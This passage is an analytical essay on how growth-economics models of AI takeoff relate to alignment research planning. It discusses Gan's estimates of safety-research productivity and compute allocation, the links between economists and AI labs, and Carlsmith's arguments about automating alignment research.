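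Much still depends on this figure. In Gan's scenario, the danger of operating the final model without any safety knowledge would be 57 times the ceiling, which is about 5 percent a month. Getting below the ceiling requires halving the danger 5.8 times, which takes about 17 months at 2.9 months per halving if all computing power goes to safety research. If fear of a foreign rival limits the whole takeoff to 30 months, no policy can guarantee that the danger will fall below the ceiling unless safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan's fitted value.

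That minimum leaves no computing power for building better AI. Under Gan's workable policy, the laboratory does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development path a year late. The policy requires 69 percent of the fitted productivity, and at that level the chance of catastrophe over the takeoff is 8 percent.

In the main scenario, AI also speeds up capabilities research but not safety research. Capabilities research becomes 28 times as fast during the takeoff, because computing power grows and better models do better research. Safety research with its usual share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of later hazard a month throughout. Gan's general equations also allow safety research to become more productive, and he examines that case, but without measurements he cannot tell which version is closer to the truth.

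Gan's work shows that the lack of a measure explains only part of the gap. He built a theoretical model without one, but for data he had to rely on other people's judgements, whereas forecasters of software progress have prices, benchmarks and computing budgets. Those data are also crude, but forecasters used them. The difference probably helps explain why they estimated returns to software research years before anyone fitted a number to safety research. However, the alignment agendas do not give the lack of a measure as a reason for leaving out growth models.

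### Separate institutions with some contact

Economists and AI forecasters have built a small, closely connected field around these models. The acknowledgements in six of the main papers show who commented on them and where they were presented or discussed.

| Paper | Selected people thanked | Seminars and other venues |
|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth and extinction risk | Davidson, Houlden, Trammell | Universities, a regional Federal Reserve bank, an economics conference on AI |
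| Jones on safety spending | Houlden, Ord, Trammell | A conference on the economics of transformative AI |
| Jones and Tonetti | Trammell | METR, universities, economics conferences |
| Whitfill and Wu | Halperin, Trammell | The Effective Altruism Forum |
| Tadepalli | Cunningham, Davidson, Trammell | OpenAI, Forethought |
| Ord | Davidson, MacAskill, Moorhouse, Shah | None listed |

Philip Trammell appears in five of the six papers and Tom Davidson in three. Most of the other people in the table study economics, forecasting or strategy. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, is the exception. The modellers' employers follow a similar pattern. Tadepalli works at GovAI and Ord at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, both of which study how to govern AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* came from the Elasticity Institute. In its *RSI Simulator*, the investment firm Paradigm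 describes the institute as a recently formed group of economists that includes METR's Tom Cunningham.

Acknowledgements are limited evidence, since they show who commented on a paper but not who read it or changed their work because of it. Tadepalli's talk at OpenAI may have reached alignment researchers, or only people who forecast capabilities. The six papers are also a small selection from a large literature.

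By 2026, some of the economists worked for the same companies as the alignment researchers. Jones is on leave from Stanford to work at the Anthropic Institute, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's notice *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. Anthropic also hired Anton Korinek to lead a study of how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. Alexander Imas, who has written about the economic benefits of highly advanced AI, joined Google, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*.

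The economists at these companies have so far published on subjects other than alignment. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, for example, lets readers enter their own predictions about AI into the model by Korinek and colleagues. Anthropic expects the Institute's research to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose task is to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. Economists at Anthropic can therefore influence how the company is run without helping to choose alignment methods.

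If lack of contact between the fields were the main obstacle, alignment researchers who had that contact should use growth models more. The best test is Shah, who has discussed intelligence explosions with Ord and worked with Anson Ho, one of the researchers who estimated r, on a 2025 paper about comparing AI benchmarks. His team's safety plan uses growth models as a reason for urgency but hardly uses them in its methods. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that contact leads alignment researchers to use growth economics for planning, and that something else keeps it out of their technical work.

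### A sensible division of labour

Perhaps alignment researchers need little from growth economics because a good method works however fast AI progresses. A technique that exposes a model's hidden mistakes is useful whether AI surpasses human researchers in 2027 or 2040. Alignment researchers can develop methods while forecasters estimate how much time is left, so nobody has to wait for agreement on r. The alignment agendas do not make this argument explicitly. Shah and colleagues come closest by choosing methods that developers can apply at short notice.

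The argument works well for a single method but less well for a choice between projects. A team choosing between a modest improvement that would take one year and a much better method that would take five would want to know how likely it is to have five years, though a rough forecast may be enough.

Automated research is a more serious challenge to this division of labour. If AI systems do most safety research, its pace will depend on how capable they are, how many chips they run on and when they start. Ord expects self-improving AI to speed up capabilities more than technical safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a tentative forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise predicts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research.

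In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds some comfort in the obstacles that alignment and capabilities research share. People will struggle to check an AI's work in many sciences. Carlsmith argues that such problems can also slow the automation of capabilities research, and that companies will spend heavily on solving them because they want to automate other valuable work. But he thinks the solutions may not carry over to alignment, since mistakes in other fields may do less harm. Automation across the sciences could also come too late in an intelligence explosion, after much of the time for alignment research has passed.

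An earlier model by Carlsmith compares a capability frontier, which advances with AI research in general, to a safety range, which advances with safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the model to argue that developers who race spend less time at each level of capability and so reach the next one with less safety progress.

The illustrative equation for safety knowledge gives a sense of the possible size of this effect. With λ = 1 and β = 2, S grows half as fast as A in the long run. Setting its growth rate equal to g/2 and solving for S gives

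S = √(2δ · C · A / g)

If A grows ten times as fast, safety knowledge at any given level of software efficiency eventually falls to 1/√10, or about a third, of what it would have been. The laboratory could make up the difference by using ten times as many chips for safety research. The size of the loss depends on β. The units of S are arbitrary, so a fall to a third does not mean that the danger triples. Still, the example shows why someone planning automated safety research would care about g and C, the quantities studied in growth models.

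Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where a laboratory should get extra chips for safety research. The laboratory he models starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capabilities research, 45 percent serving customers and 5 percent in safety research. Taking chips from customers reduces their services immediately, while taking them from capabilities research delays both better AI and the time when that research's chips become free for other uses. Gan finds that taking chips from capabilities research does less harm if customers will get less than about 64 percent of computing power after the takeoff. Above that share, taking them from customers does less harm, because customers would lose more from the delay.

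In his baseline, taking the chips from customers and using more of them early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the takeoff. If the initial chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These results assume the same unmeasured value for the productivity of safety research as Gan's other paper.

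In Jones's *Life and Growth* and Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, societies shift research towards safety as they get richer. Gan instead recommends concentrating safety research early, because knowledge gained at the start protects people during every later stage. He attributes the difference to his assumptions that lost services count equally at every date, that the danger ends with the takeoff, and that the rate of learning depends on the share of computing power that safety research gets, not the amount. A safety team that wanted advice on when to ask for computing power would first have to decide which assumptions fit its situation.

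In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Gan's equation for learning shows what a share of that size might achieve. He assumes that half of safety learning at the usual 5 percent share needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half rises with the square root of the share. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent then doubles the second half, making total learning 1.5 times as fast. Even devoting all computing power to safety would make it only 2.7 times as fast. If the real returns are that low, more chips will help safety research much less than an early start or a slower takeoff would.

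So far, these results matter more to the people who divide up a laboratory's chips than to those who design alignment methods. Gan treats alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing as contributions to a single stock of knowledge, so a team leader with a fifth of the company's chips would still have to choose among them and would need to know how much protection each provides. Dividing the chips is also difficult because, as Gan notes, observers struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and genuine safety research can make AI more capable.
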